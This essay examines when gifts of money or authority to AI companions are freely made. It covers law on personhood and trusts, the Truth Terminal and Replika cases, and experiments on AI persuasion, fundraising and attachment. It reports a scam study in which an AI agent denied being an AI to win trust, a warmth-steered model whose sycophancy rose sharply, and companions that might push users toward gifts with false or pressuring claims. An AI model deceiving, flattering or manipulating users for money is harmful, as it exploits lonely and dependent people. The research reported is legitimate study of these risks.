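# When is a gift of wealth or authority to a digital mind freely made?

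## What is a gift to a digital mind, and who would receive it today?

A gift to a digital mind is a transfer of money, property or decision-making power that a person makes to benefit an AI system. A digital mind is an AI system that has experiences or interests, or that the donor believes has them. This definition does not assume that any current system does. People mostly want to give to AI companions, which are chatbots used for friendship, romance or emotional support. Some companies sell chatbots for that purpose, as Luka does with Replika, and some users make a companion out of a general assistant such as ChatGPT.

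Gifts to digital minds are rare so far. In 2024 a venture capitalist sent about $50,000 in bitcoin to a chatbot, and a retired professor in Pittsburgh reportedly provides for her AI companion in her will. Some philosophers argue that future digital minds could have strong moral claims on human resources. Courts have long dealt with gifts that look generous but may not have been freely made, such as those that elderly people make to carers, advisers or religious leaders. English, American and Australian law all have rules for undoing such gifts. No reported decision appears to apply those rules to a gift to an AI system, so extending them to digital minds means arguing by analogy.

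A court would have to determine who received such a gift before asking whether it was freely made, and at present the recipient is never the AI.

### Why an AI system cannot own the gift

Only a legal person can own property. Kaarthika Thakker, a law student writing for the *Berkeley Technology Law Journal*, writes that legal personhood confers the ability to sue, make contracts and own things, and points out that corporations have it although they are fictions and feel nothing. Sentience is therefore not the test, but someone with the power to make law has to confer the status, and no legislature in Britain, the United States or Australia has conferred it on an AI system. The UK Supreme Court addressed a related question in *Thaler v Comptroller-General of Patents* (2023), holding that an AI system named DABUS could not be an inventor because it was a machine and not a person.

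Money that a donor means for an AI therefore goes to the company that runs it, a trustee, a human keeper, or whoever controls the crypto wallet that bears the AI's name. That person or company is the recipient, and the one a court would order to pay the money back.

Several American states have passed or tried to pass laws to this effect, and Ohio's House Bill 469 is a wide-ranging example. The bill would declare AI systems nonsentient, deny them legal personhood, and bar them from marrying, leading a business, owning property or bearing liability, according to *H.B. 469 Bill Analysis* (Strohacker, 2025), written for the state's Legislative Service Commission. The definition of AI in the Ohio General Assembly's *H. B. No. 469* starts with any software, machine or system that can simulate humanlike cognitive functions, which would clearly include a companion chatbot.

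The bill is not law. FastDemocracy's tracking page, *Declare A.I. systems nonsentient; prohibit legal personhood*, shows that it was introduced on September 23, 2025 and referred to the House Technology and Innovation Committee on October 1. The Ohio House of Representatives' *House Bill 469* lists committee hearings on October 21 and November 4. As of March 2026, the tracker showed no vote in either chamber. The bill lapses unless both chambers pass it by the end of 2026, when the current General Assembly ends.

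Missouri legislators introduced a similar bill, H.B. 1462. Fox News' *Ohio lawmaker proposes comprehensive ban marrying AI systems granting legal personhood* describes it alongside Idaho's H.B. 720 of 2022, which did become law. North Dakota (2023) and Utah (2024) later passed statutes that deny AI systems legal personhood.

These measures change less for a donor than their wording suggests. They forbid AI systems to own property, which AI systems could not do anyway, and they leave the donor free to pay a company or a trustee. The sentience clause, quoted in *Ohio House Bill 469*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, might matter more. It would declare AI systems to be "nonsentient entities for all purposes under the laws of this state", so a trustee in Ohio could not defend a fund on the ground that it served a being with interests of its own.

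The law could also move in the other direction. *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* (Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues, 2025) treats personhood as a bundle of rights and duties that a society can assign separately, without first settling whether the recipient is conscious. This approach has precedents. Maritime law lets a claimant sue a ship itself, and a court can seize the ship and sell it to pay the judgment, because the owner may be abroad or hidden behind shell companies. In 2017 New Zealand gave legal personhood to the Whanganui River, which local Māori regard as an ancestor. The paper describes a hypothetical AI agent that earns its own server costs and keeps running for years after its owner dies. If the agent then did harm, a court could seize its working capital, provided that the law let it have any.

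This is a serious argument for letting some AI systems hold assets, but it fits companions badly. A companion is owned by its provider, and Leibo and colleagues discuss companions mainly as a danger, because long interaction designed to build a bond leaves the user open to exploitation. Even as a legal person, an AI might well need human representatives to act in its name and administer its funds, as the Whanganui River does.

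### The forms a gift can take

Lawyers distinguish void transfers from voidable ones, which affects what a donor can get back. A void transfer never had legal effect, so the property still belongs to the donor even if someone else holds it. A voidable transfer is valid until a court sets it aside. The donor loses the right to undo it if she waits too long or confirms the gift after learning the truth, and she cannot recover the property from someone who has since bought it in good faith.

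A **lifetime gift** is a transfer that the donor makes while alive, for nothing in return. It needs somebody capable of receiving it. A deed giving £10,000 "to Lucas", where Lucas is a chatbot, is void because there is nobody to take the money. A donor is more likely to complete a payment to a company or a keeper while thinking of the AI as the real owner, because banks pay into accounts and every account has a human or corporate holder. That payment is valid but may be voidable. In *Pitt v Holt* (2013) the UK Supreme Court confirmed that a judge can set aside a gift if a grave mistake caused it, usually one about the transaction's legal nature or a basic fact, and if leaving the mistake uncorrected would be unjust. A donor who sincerely believed that the chatbot would own the money has a fair argument under that test.

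A **bequest** is a transfer by will, which takes effect at death. A gift of "£10,000 to my Replika" fails for the same reason as the deed, and the money goes to whoever inherits the residue, which is what is left of the estate. The rest of the will stands. If the donor left the whole residue to the chatbot, her next of kin would take it under the intestacy rules, which may be what she was trying to prevent.

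**Fund for running costs.** The donor gives money to a trustee, who must use it to keep the companion running. Since *Morice v Bishop of Durham* (1804), English courts have required a private trust to have a beneficiary who can go to court to enforce it. A trust for a mere purpose is void unless the purpose is charitable, and the money returns to the donor or her estate. The few old exceptions include trusts for graves and for animals. In *Re Dean* (1889), for example, the judge upheld a yearly sum for the care of a dead man's horses and hounds. The Court of Appeal refused to add to the exceptions in *Re Endacott* (1960), so an advocate who argued that a companion is much like a pet would probably lose. The fund might well succeed in an American state, because the Uniform Trust Code, a model statute that most states have adopted in some form, allows trusts for non-charitable purposes, though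 it typically limits their enforcement to 21 years.

A user who buys a subscription from a provider gets something in return, so the law treats the payment as a contract, not a gift. The company owns the money outright and owes the customer whatever its terms promise. A large voluntary payment to keep a digital mind running is harder to classify as a contract, gift or trust. If the paperwork restricts the money to that use and keeps it separate from the company's own funds, the donor may be able to recover it under *Barclays Bank v Quistclose* (1970) if the purpose fails. In that case, the House of Lords held that money lent for one stated purpose went back to the lender when the purpose failed. If the company just added the payment to its own funds, the donor would have only the rights of an ordinary customer.

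Whichever form she chooses, the donor does not control what she is paying for. *Chatbot lovers foreshadow AI's new normal* (Jones, 2026) reported that OpenAI planned to shut down GPT-4o, on which many users had built companions, and that some of those users mourned it. *Chatbot attachment issues* (Harvard Gazette, 2026) describes the earlier case of Replika, whose maker removed a function in February 2023 after an Italian regulator raised concerns about minors. Users wrote that their companion was "gone" or had become "someone else". A deed that sets up a running-cost fund would have to define what must keep running, which could be the underlying model, the stored memories of past conversations or the manner of speaking. The model, at least, normally belongs to the company, and a trustee cannot compel the company to keep offering it unless the company has agreed to.

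### Two real cases

Truth Terminal is a chatbot built by the researcher Andy Ayrey, with its own account on X. The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen took an interest in it in July 2024. According to the International Business Times' *Permissionless Funding*, the bot posted plans that included a crypto token, which only users who had engaged enough with it could buy. Andreessen called the terms "acceptable" and asked for a wallet address. Protos' *Marc Andreessen gave an AI agent $50,000 of bitcoin* (2024) dates the payment to July 9 and confirms that it went to a wallet the bot had posted. *Truth Terminal* (Horowitz and Andreessen, 2024), a podcast from Andreessen's firm, describes the payment as a grant.

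The evidence on who held the money is thin. All Global News' *Truth Terminal*, a page that looks like a repost of another outlet's article, reports that the bitcoin went into a dedicated wallet that Ayrey could not access directly, and that any withdrawal needed approval from both him and a group called the Truth Terminal council. If this is right, several people jointly controlled the money and the bot could not spend any of it without them. That would not settle who owned it, however. An English court would have to decide whether Ayrey and the council owned the bitcoin themselves or held it on trust. A trust merely to further the chatbot's projects would fail under the rule against private purpose trusts, and the money would still belong to Andreessen.

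The sum at stake soon grew after an anonymous developer created a token named GOAT and Truth Terminal endorsed it in its posts. The token's market value reached about $300 million, according to Horowitz and Andreessen. All Global News put the wallet's contents at roughly $37.5 million.

Nobody has suggested that Andreessen did not choose freely. He was rich and amused, and he knew what he was dealing with. Ayrey's role is more relevant to later donors. He told reporters that the bot's tweets were its own, but he also filtered them before posting, and Protos reports that he admitted the system often relies on human discretion. So a man with a stake in the project had filtered the appeal before it reached Andreessen.

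The second case is closer to ordinary life. NDTV's *Retired US Professor Falls In Love With AI Chatbot Husband* reports that Alaina Winters, a retired professor from Pittsburgh, lost her wife Donna in 2023 after a long illness. About a year later, Winters bought a one-week trial of Replika for £5.50. According to Gulf News' *Is forming deep emotional bonds, even falling in love, with AI*, she named the companion Lucas, came to regard it as her husband, and bought a lifetime subscription for £230.

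According to press reports, her will makes arrangements for Lucas but leaves it no money. These reports are second-hand, and a will normally stays private until its maker dies, so the wording can't be checked. If the reports are accurate, the will transfers nothing to anyone for Lucas's benefit. A wish about a companion is probably not legally binding, and Luka's terms would determine what an executor could do with the Replika account. The only known transfer is the £230, which went to the company for a service.

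A will being drafted in Abu Dhabi concerns authority rather than money. It would require a child's guardians to consult ChatGPT before major decisions, according to the Khaleej Times article *UAE mother writes ChatGPT into will to guide son's upbringing* (2026). The draft expressly gives ChatGPT no appointment and no power over the child, and neither a court nor the registry has accepted it yet. Giving an AI real authority would raise problems that giving it money does not.

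### A moral reason to give

Besides loneliness and love, a donor might be moved by how much good the gift could do. Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom argue in *Sharing the World with Digital Minds* (2021) that some future digital minds could be super-beneficiaries, beings that gain far more wellbeing than a human from the same resources because they are cheap to run, think faster or feel more intensely. As an invented example, suppose £25,000 can either keep a person in comfort for a year or run a digital mind for a year, and the digital mind's life is just as good but passes a hundred times as fast. Then £250,000 buys ten good years for the human or a thousand for the digital mind. Even if the donor thinks there is only a 1% chance that the system feels anything, the gift buys it an expected ten good years, the same as for the human. This argument assumes the speed and quality of the digital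 mind's experience, counts only total wellbeing across beings, and requires that the money buy running time rather than disappear into a company's general revenue. Shulman and Bostrom also look for arrangements in which humans do very well. Still, a donor could hold this view after careful thought, so a court would be wrong to treat every such gift as a symptom of confusion.

### What a free choice requires

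Ruth Faden and Tom Beauchamp, in *A History and Theory of Informed Consent* (1986), count an act as autonomous when a person does it intentionally, with understanding, and without controlling influences. The understanding and independence must be substantial but need not be perfect. They do not regard honest persuasion as control, and they hold that manipulation controls only some of the choices it influences. Manipulation is roughly influence that works by deceiving people, pressuring them or bypassing their judgement instead of giving reasons, though philosophers dispute the exact definition.

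A gift is freely made when the giver has adequate information, freedom from control, and capacity, which is the mental ability to understand and weigh the particular decision. English law has several doctrines that developed separately and protect different conditions, rather than a single test of voluntariness.

| Condition | Doctrine | What a court asks | Effect on a lifetime gift |
|---|---|---|---|
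| Adequate information | Misrepresentation; mistake | Did a false statement, or a grave mistake, cause the gift? | Voidable |
| Freedom from control | Undue influence | Did the gift result from one party's abuse, proved or presumed, of influence over the other? | Voidable |
| Freedom from control | Duress | Did an illegitimate threat produce it? | Voidable |
| Capacity | Mental incapacity | Could the donor understand and weigh this decision? | Usually void, as in *Re Beaney* (1978) |
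| All of them, indirectly | Unconscionability | Did one side exploit the other's serious disadvantage, or impose grossly unfair terms? | Voidable |

Unconscionability fits the scheme least well. It depends on the stronger party's conduct as much as on the donor's state of mind, and the donor's disadvantage may be ignorance, dependence or mental frailty.

Bolwig (2026), in *When AI Becomes A Friend*, stresses that an intense or apparently unwise relationship with an AI does not by itself show that a person lacks mental capacity. The note discusses the Mental Capacity Act 2005, which governs such questions in England and Wales. The Act's test applies to a particular decision, and the inability to make that decision must result from an impairment or disturbance of the mind or brain. A donor may be capable of choosing to chat with an AI companion every evening but, because of such an impairment,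 be unable to weigh a gift of most of her savings to its maker.

Undue influence, duress and unconscionability usually involve a wrongdoer, and in law a wrongdoer must be a person or a company. If a chatbot's messages pressured the donor, the donor has to connect those messages to the provider that took the money. Mistake and incapacity need no wrongdoer, so they may be easier to use against an AI company where the facts support them.

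### An invented example: the retired teacher

Suppose a retired teacher, aged 71, has £400,000 in savings and has talked with an AI companion every day for two years. She then pays its provider £250,000 for a fund meant to keep the companion running.

The provider receives the money, since the companion owns nothing. The teacher has transferred five-eighths of her savings to a company that can alter or retire the companion, subject to whatever it has promised her. If the documents create a trust for the companion's upkeep, an English court would probably hold the trust void and order the money returned to her. If she made an outright gift and only expressed a hope about its use, the money belongs to the provider unless she can show that one of the doctrines applies. Much then depends on what the companion told her about the fund, what the provider knew, whether anyone independent advised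 her, and whether she understood that the money would never belong to the companion. The example leaves these facts open.

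## How far can an AI persuade people to part with money?

The retired teacher's case depends partly on what her companion told her before she paid. A provider that takes the money has a reason to make such conversations persuasive. Researchers have begun to measure how persuasive an AI system can be when it is instructed to raise money.

Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, compared an AI with professional fundraisers. They gave 2,888 paid online participants a £1 bonus each and, after a text conversation, let them donate any part of it to Save the Children. Some participants talked to Claude Opus 4.6, a language model made by Anthropic, and some to one of 18 canvassers from AppcoUK, a firm that had raised money for the same charity from 2016 to 2023. The canvassers earned £140 an hour, with a chance of a cash prize. A control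 group chatted with an AI about a neutral topic. The researchers instructed the persuading AI to give concrete facts about what an individual donation achieves. A typical conversation lasted ten minutes, and nobody told the participants whether their partner was human.

People who talked to the AI gave 21.3p more on average than the control group, and people who talked to a canvasser gave 6.6p more. The AI therefore raised 14.7p more per person than the canvassers did, with a margin of error of about 3.4p. The share of people who gave something was 6 percentage points higher with the AI than with the canvassers, and those who gave also gave larger amounts.

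In September 2026, about four and a half months later, the researchers gave the same people a fresh £1 and asked again. They could no longer detect any effect of the earlier conversation, whether with the AI or a canvasser. They had not published a plan for this follow-up in advance. It also measured a new decision, so it does not show that anyone regretted the first gift. But it suggests that the urge to give was short-lived, which is a reason for a waiting period before a large gift.

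### Speed and volume

Hackenburg and colleagues had already run three studies on opinions, with a wider range of human persuaders. Participants rated their agreement with a UK policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with a human or an AI, and then rated it again. The table shows how much each human group shifted ratings on average, compared with a neutral chat, and how much more the AI shifted them.

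| Human persuaders | Preparation | Shift (points) | AI's lead (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 132 random online workers | None | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| 87 top performers in a persuasion tournament | About 3 hours of live practice | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| 56 elite debaters | About 8 hours of paid research; helped choose the topics | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| 43 of the same debaters, after coaching | A further 8 hours with a coaching tool | 9.7 | 4.1 |
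| 19 professional canvassers | Topics a week in advance | 6.9 | 5.9 |

Every debater had reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition, and four were world champions. The coaching tool let them practise against the AI that had beaten them, read its instructions, and see what it would have written at any point in their past conversations. They improved slightly, but not by enough to rule out chance.

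A debater's reply averaged 54 words and took about 95 seconds, while the AI produced 294 words in under a second. When the researchers held the AI to roughly the debaters' length and pace, its lead over the coached debaters fell to zero, and the number of checkable factual claims it made in a conversation fell from about 37 to about 12. Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the average number of such claims accounted for 89% of the variation in how far opinions moved, while the number of accurate claims accounted for 75%. These correlations between group averages can't prove that making more claims caused opinions to move further, but they fit well with the AI losing its lead when its replies were shorter and slower.

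The AI's advantage seems to come from presenting ordinary arguments at an unusually high rate. However, the researchers tested the slowed version only on opinions, and other work suggests that giving may not depend on that rate, so a slower chatbot would not necessarily raise less money.

### Changing minds and getting people to act

*Artificial Intelligence Can Persuade People to Take Political Actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026) reports two experiments on 14,779 British adults. AI models urged participants to sign real petitions with their own names and email addresses, on subjects from nuclear disarmament to the treatment of pigs. The conversations raised the signing rate by 12.8 percentage points in the first experiment and 19.7 in the second.

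The first experiment also measured how much participants donated to the organisation behind each petition from a bonus of 50p to £4. The AI raised donations by 8p on average. Where the bonus was £2 or £4, the increase was 12p, which is 3% to 6% of the money available. This share is much smaller than in the Save the Children study, where the AI set out to raise donations and argued for a single well-known charity. The rate of 21p in the pound therefore can't be assumed to apply generally, or to somebody's savings.

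Across 15 combinations of AI model and instructions, the effect on people's opinions had almost no correlation with the effect on signing (0.05, where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one). The second experiment compared eight strategies. Giving facts about the issue was among the best ways to change opinions, but it raised signing the least, by 16.2 points. Helping people make a concrete plan raised it by 21.2 points, and leading them step by step from shared values to an explicit pledge raised it by 20.6. An AI that was free to mix all the strategies raised it the most, by 23.7 points.

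In an exploratory analysis, opinions shifted mainly among people who had not supported the petition beforehand, while the effect on signing was concentrated among people who already supported it. If this pattern holds for gifts, the people most likely to pay a digital mind's provider are users who already think that the digital mind matters. The AI would only have to prompt them to act on that view. This is some reason to regard such gifts as freely made, since acting on a value one already holds is a fairly good example of a free choice, unless the AI also instilled the value.

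### An adviser with nothing to sell

An AI that only gives advice seems to have much less effect. Maier, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations*, entered participants in a lottery for £97 and asked them to decide beforehand how much of the prize they would give to the Against Malaria Foundation. Donations averaged £25.80 among those who first discussed the decision with ChatGPT, £28.30 among those who discussed it with another participant, and £30.40 among those who discussed it with nobody. These differences could be due to chance. With about 140 people in each group, the experiment may have been too small to detect an effect of a few pounds.

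The participants rated the AI as much more rational, trustworthy and convincing than the human advisers, yet it did not change what they gave. This may be because it went along with them. When the researchers asked the model directly how to divide the prize, it gave all £97 to charity in all 20 attempts. In conversations where it suggested a figure, the average was £36.70, almost the same as the human advisers' £35.90.

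The obvious difference from the Save the Children study is the instructions. Maier and colleagues told the model to expect a request for advice, while Hackenburg and colleagues told theirs to get donations. (The sums, charities and models also differed, so the comparison is rough.) A court looking at a gift to a companion's provider would therefore want to know what the provider had instructed or trained the companion to do. The donor's own impression may not help much, because people in the lottery study who felt their adviser agreed with them also tended to find the adviser less manipulative, whether it was a human or an AI.

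### A week of friendly messages

All these conversations lasted minutes. In *Love, Lies, and Language Models*, Gressel, Pankajakshan and colleagues (2025) tested over a week of conversation whether AI could take over part of the work in romance-baiting scams. In these scams, a fraudster spends weeks building a friendship or romance by text and then steers the victim towards a fake investment platform.

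Twenty-two participants each chatted on WhatsApp with two partners for at least 15 minutes a day. They believed both were human, but one was an AI agent, built mainly on Claude 3.7 Sonnet, that made typing errors, paused before answering, and denied being an AI if asked. The chats stayed platonic. On the seventh day, each partner asked the participant to install a harmless app. About ten participants (46%) agreed when the AI asked, compared with about four (18%) when the human did. Participants also trusted the AI more and sent it most of their messages.

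The numbers are small, and the comparison between human and AI partners is imperfect. The human partners were university recruits with six hours of training, not experienced fraudsters, and they recommended a puzzle app while the AI recommended a productivity app. Installing a free app is also very different from sending money. Gressel and colleagues interviewed 145 people who had worked inside scam operations, many of them victims of trafficking. All 34 interviewed from late 2024 onwards reported using ChatGPT daily, but insiders across the whole group said senior human staff handled the final stage, when the victim pays.

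Consent is easy to judge here because the participants agreed to a request from a person who did not exist. If they had sent money, it would have been because of a lie about who was asking. Most owners of AI companions know they are talking to software, so a challenge to their gifts would usually need a different basis.

### When does persuasion become manipulation?

Faden and Beauchamp hold that honest persuasion is not control, however well it works. A good teacher changes more minds than a bad one, but we don't think her pupils are less free. So the fact that an AI raises three times as much as a canvasser does not by itself make the donations less voluntary. It matters how the AI got the money. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018) sorts most philosophical accounts of manipulation into three groups, which treat it as bypassing reason, as trickery,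 or as pressure.

**Bypassing reason**, taken literally, means influencing people without the influence reaching conscious thought, as people imagine subliminal advertising does. The experiments did not do this, since participants read arguments, answered them and then rated their strength.

Daniel Susser, Beate Roessler and Helen Nissenbaum offer a broader version, in which manipulation is hidden influence that the target hasn't noticed and could not easily notice. Other philosophers say that influence is manipulative if the persuader hides their intentions. The petition experiments come close to this, because the researchers told the AI not to reveal that it was trying to persuade, though a participant whose chat partner kept returning to a petition could probably guess. The main objection to these accounts is that nagging and guilt trips hide nothing, and most people would still call them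 manipulative.

On the **trickery** account, a manipulator gets someone to adopt something faulty, such as a false belief, a misplaced emotion or a bad reason presented as a good one. The findings here are more worrying. In the studies by Hackenburg and colleagues, the share of a persuader's claims that were false was almost unrelated to the listener's sense that the persuader had lied or made things up (r = 0.05). False claims were also about as closely associated with persuasion as true ones. Listeners could barely tell that some AI models were more accurate than the human persuaders and others far less accurate.

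Whether a listener who believed a false claim was tricked may depend on whether the speaker knew it was false. Claudia Mills says a manipulator offers reasons that he knows are bad. This test is hard to apply to a language model, because people dispute whether it knows anything. Jason Hanna asks only whether the reasons are in fact bad, which a fact-checker could establish. English law is closer to Hanna here, because a court can undo a gift caused by a false statement even if the speaker believed the statement was true.

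Michael Klenk argues in *Interpersonal Manipulation* that the trickery account handles many standard examples but fails in the cases that matter most. His own view is roughly that manipulators are careless, in that they choose whatever works without caring whether it shows the other person real reasons. A model that a company has trained to bring in payments fits this description rather well, even when everything it writes is true.

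A manipulator may also apply pressure by making it unpleasant to refuse, without going as far as a threat. Faden, Beauchamp and Nancy King give the example of a patient who takes a drug because the doctor will be upset otherwise. A stranger in an online study can apply little pressure of this kind, though a companion whom the user loves could apply more. Still, some of the petition strategies made refusing psychologically harder. One asked people to imagine how they would feel if they failed to act, and the stepwise pledge made a refusal look inconsistent with what the person had just said. In the Save the Children study, the AI was instructed to give facts, but participants still rated it 12.6 points higher than the canvassers on a 100-point scale for drawing them into commitments. They rated it higher on everything else too, so this may reflect a general feeling of having been convinced.

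All eight petition strategies worked, and their effects were fairly similar in size. The size of an effect is therefore weak evidence of whether the AI informed people or pressured them, and a court would need the transcript to find out.

Even a transcript might not show whether an AI persuaded someone rationally or manipulated them. El-Sayed, Akbulut and colleagues (2024), in *A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI*, define manipulative output as output that exploits mental shortcuts and biases, or misrepresents information, in ways likely to degrade a person's decision-making. They contrast it with rational persuasion, which relies on relevant facts and sound reasons, but admit that the distinction is hard to maintain in practice. An AI that makes 37 factual claims in a quarter of an hour might persuade a listener in several ways. Each claim may add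 a little to the case, a longer list may be more likely to include the one argument that the listener cares about, or the listener may take the length of the list as a sign that the case is strong. In the first two cases the listener is responding to reasons, provided that the claims are true. In the third, the AI is exploiting a mental shortcut, which could be manipulation by El-Sayed and colleagues' definition. Hackenburg and colleagues say that they cannot distinguish between these explanations with their data.

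There is weak evidence against the third explanation, that the AI simply overwhelmed its listeners. Opinions that people form without much thought tend to fade quickly, so if this explanation were right, the AI's effect should have faded faster than that of the human persuaders. After five to ten months, the AI's effect on opinions had dropped from 12.9 points to 1.9 and the humans' from 7.3 to 0.4, so the AI had kept at least as large a share of its effect.

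### A sound argument from a superior persuader

Suppose an AI companion presents Shulman and Bostrom's case for super-beneficiaries to a wealthy user, and that every fact in it is true and the conclusion follows. She gives the provider £50,000 to run more digital minds. If a friend had made the same argument less skilfully, she would have kept the money.

This gift can be defended as free because she understood the argument and acted on it, and the only objection is that the speaker was persuasive. Peter Singer's essay *Famine, Affluence, and Morality* (1972) has moved readers to give away a good part of their incomes, and few people consider those gifts suspect because Singer writes well.

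The case against is that the AI might have been able to talk her into the same gift with false claims. If it could have, the soundness of the argument played no part in her decision, and she was just lucky that it was sound. This is a real possibility, given the finding that listeners barely notice false claims. But that finding comes from short chats with strangers about public policy, and someone giving away £50,000 has far more reason to check.

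This objection would also imply that most patients never consent to surgery, since few can tell a sound medical argument from a plausible fake. Patients rely on their doctors, which is reasonable because doctors have training, duties and something to lose if they lie. So the test should be whether the AI would have made the argument if it had been unsound but just as profitable, rather than whether the listener could tell the difference.

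A model whose provider rewards it for payments may well give whatever reasons bring in money, whether or not they are good. Even if the reasons turn out to be good, Moti Gorin would have grounds to call the influence manipulative, because he defines manipulation as influence that deliberately fails to track reasons. Mills would disagree, since the person was offered good reasons. Gorin's account seems better suited to the question of consent, because a gift can be right without being free, as when a robber forces someone to donate to famine relief.

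El-Sayed and colleagues point out that rational persuasion can still lead to harm when the listener lacks a relevant fact. If the provider puts the £50,000 into general revenue and the companion does not mention it, the companion's argument, though sound, supports a different gift from the one the donor is making.

A donor could protect herself by having an equally capable AI with no stake in the outcome argue against the gift. If she still wanted to give, it would be hard to attribute the gift to the first AI's skill. The method is imperfect, because the order of the two conversations might affect the result, and two rapid streams of claims are even harder to check than one. But it does address what makes the case troubling, which is that only one side had a superior advocate.

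### What the experiments leave open

The sums in these experiments were tiny windfalls. A participant giving away 21p of a bonus she received minutes earlier has little reason to think hard about it. The retired teacher's £250,000 was most of what she had, and people may resist persuasion much more when they have that much to lose. Maier and colleagues offered a larger prize, but participants made their decisions before anyone had won it, and the AI was not trying to persuade them.

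The setting probably made persuasion easier, because the researchers paid participants to sit through a conversation that many would otherwise have left. But the persuaders were strangers, which probably made it harder, whereas a companion may have had two years to learn what persuades its user and to win her affection. Hackenburg and colleagues note that messages within existing relationships can be unusually effective, and they leave open whether the effects of repeated conversations accumulate.

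The recipient was also always a charity or campaigning group, never the AI or the company behind it. Donors might be more suspicious of an AI that asks for money for its own upkeep, or they might be more easily moved. A limited search found no experiment that tested this. Despite its title, *Will you donate money to a chatbot?* (Novozhilova, Huang and colleagues, 2024) studied 76 students' donations to an animal rescue charity, and a researcher in another room typed the chatbot's replies from a script. Giving the chatbot a name and a life story did not raise donations, but there was little room for an increase because about 82% of the students offered the full $10 they stood to win in a raffle.

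Truth Terminal asked for money for its own projects, but one rich donor's gift is weak evidence of how other people would respond. A better test would have an AI ask ordinary users for their own money, varying only whether the appeal is for a charity, the AI's provider or the AI's own running costs.

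## What does attachment to an AI companion do to a decision to give?

People make most of their large gifts to those they love. Parents help their children buy houses, and widowers leave money to the friends who looked after them. People don't usually consider these gifts involuntary just because the giver was attached to the recipient. If the retired teacher's love for her companion were enough to make her £250,000 payment unfree, many ordinary bequests would be unfree too.

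So if something is wrong with her gift, it has to be more than attachment. The love might be one-sided, she might have become dependent on the companion, or the provider might have built the bond to profit from it. Gabriel, Manzini and colleagues (2024) draw a similar line in *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants*, arguing that relationships with AI assistants should benefit the user, preserve her autonomy, and not rest on "unwarranted emotional entanglement or material dependence". The hard part is deciding when entanglement is unwarranted.

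### When love is a problem

One-sided love doesn't make a gift unfree. People leave money for the care of their dogs, and to football clubs where nobody knows them. One-sidedness matters only if the donor gives because she believes the love is mutual. If the teacher would have paid even after becoming convinced that the companion felt nothing, the one-sidedness is no objection to her gift. Otherwise, she may have given because of a mistaken belief, which is a problem with her information rather than her freedom.

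A donor's own account might not settle whether attachment to the companion influenced her gift. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (Freire, Nahon and colleagues, 2026) argues that people who know they are talking to a computer may still respond as if it had a human-like mind. It calls this linguistic pareidolia, by analogy with seeing faces in clouds. The donor could truthfully tell her solicitor that the companion is software and still give because she feels loved by it.

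Dependence is more serious. Psychiatric Times (2026) reports that when Character.AI, a large companion service, restricted access for under-18s, young users wrote of losing the only "person" who listened to them. An adult in that position who refused to pay for her companion's upkeep could lose her only confidant. A dog owner who pays £8,000 for an operation also faces a painful choice, and we still regard the payment as her own decision. But the vet didn't make the dog ill, whereas a provider decides whether the companion keeps running. Dependence therefore seems to damage consent most when whoever receives the money also controls what the donor fears losing.

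The purpose of the bond matters too. An old man may be equally fond of a loving daughter and a fortune-hunter who both visit him every day, but most people would trust only his gift to the daughter. Companion companies have a commercial interest in attachment. ACF Investment Bank's *Investment Opportunity* (2026), which advertises an unnamed companion platform to buyers, claims that the platform's data on emotional interactions will keep improving "personalization, retention, and conversational depth", and suggests elderly care support as a future service. This sales pitch shows a plan to keep subscribers rather than to obtain gifts, but a company that measures its success by retention has a reason to make leaving hard.

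A company might also create such a bond unintentionally. Developers commonly train models on people's ratings of short conversations, and if people prefer warm replies, the models become warmer. Researchers had to vary that warmth deliberately to find out what it does to users over time.

### Four weeks with a warmer chatbot

*Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025) reports two randomised trials of relationship-seeking AI with 3,534 British adults. Relationship-seeking models show warmth, claim feelings or experiences, and try to build a bond with the user.

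The researchers controlled the model's warmth with a steering vector. A language model turns text into long lists of numbers and passes them through a series of layers. The researchers collected thousands of pairs of replies, one warm and one distant, and searched for a list of numbers that made the warm reply more likely when they added it at one layer, and the distant reply more likely when they subtracted it. They multiplied this list, the steering vector, by a number between −1 and +1 to set how warm the model was. At +1 it was warmest, at 0 it behaved as usual, and at −1 it was cold and formal. They used five such versions of Llama-3.1-70B, an openly available model from Meta. They used steering instead of written instructions, which would have been simpler, because users can talk a model out of its instructions. In tests, the steered model kept its manner when users asked it to change.

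In the main trial, 2,028 people signed up to talk to one version of the model for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. In the other, 1,506 people had a single session and answered more questions about a month later. Within each trial, the researchers randomly assigned people to a version of the model, to personal or political topics, and to a model with or without memory of earlier conversations. They did not randomly assign people to one trial or the other, so comparisons between one conversation and a month of conversations are weaker evidence.

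The table gives the average difference between the warm versions and the distant ones in the four-week trial, on scales from 0 to 100.

| What participants rated | Warm minus distant (points) |
|---|---|
| How engaging the AI was | +7.40 |
| How likeable it was | +5.44 |
| How helpful it was | +0.22 (could be chance) |
| Sadness that the week's conversations were over | +6.04 |
| Feeling connected and understood | +10.34 |
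| Seeing the AI as a friend rather than a tool | +14.48 |
| Intention to seek AI companionship in future | +5.83 |
| Belief that AI is actually conscious or has feelings | +4.93 |

These are modest effects, but they came from short daily chats with a model that the participants hadn't chosen. Moderate warmth, at +0.5, produced the most attachment, while full strength put some people off. Kirk and colleagues scored 100 models released between 2023 and 2025 and found that the typical 2025 model was about as warm as their own at +0.28. Ordinary assistants may therefore already be fairly close to the level of warmth that produces the most attachment. A third of the people in the four-week trial had used AI for companionship, social interaction or emotional support in the previous year, and general assistants such as ChatGPT were much more common for this than dedicated companion apps.

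Two side results are relevant to gifts. Among people whose model had no memory of earlier conversations, those with a warm version rated it 13.2 points higher for seeming to remember them. A donor who gives because she believes her companion knows her well could be mistaken, even if her affection is genuine. The steering vector also made the model more inclined to tell users what they want to hear. On a standard test of this tendency, called sycophancy, the rate rose from 36.9% to 88.6% as steering went from −1.5 to +1.5, a slightly wider range than in the trials. A user who asks a warm companion whether to make a gift she already favours is probably not getting an independent opinion.

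### Wanting without liking

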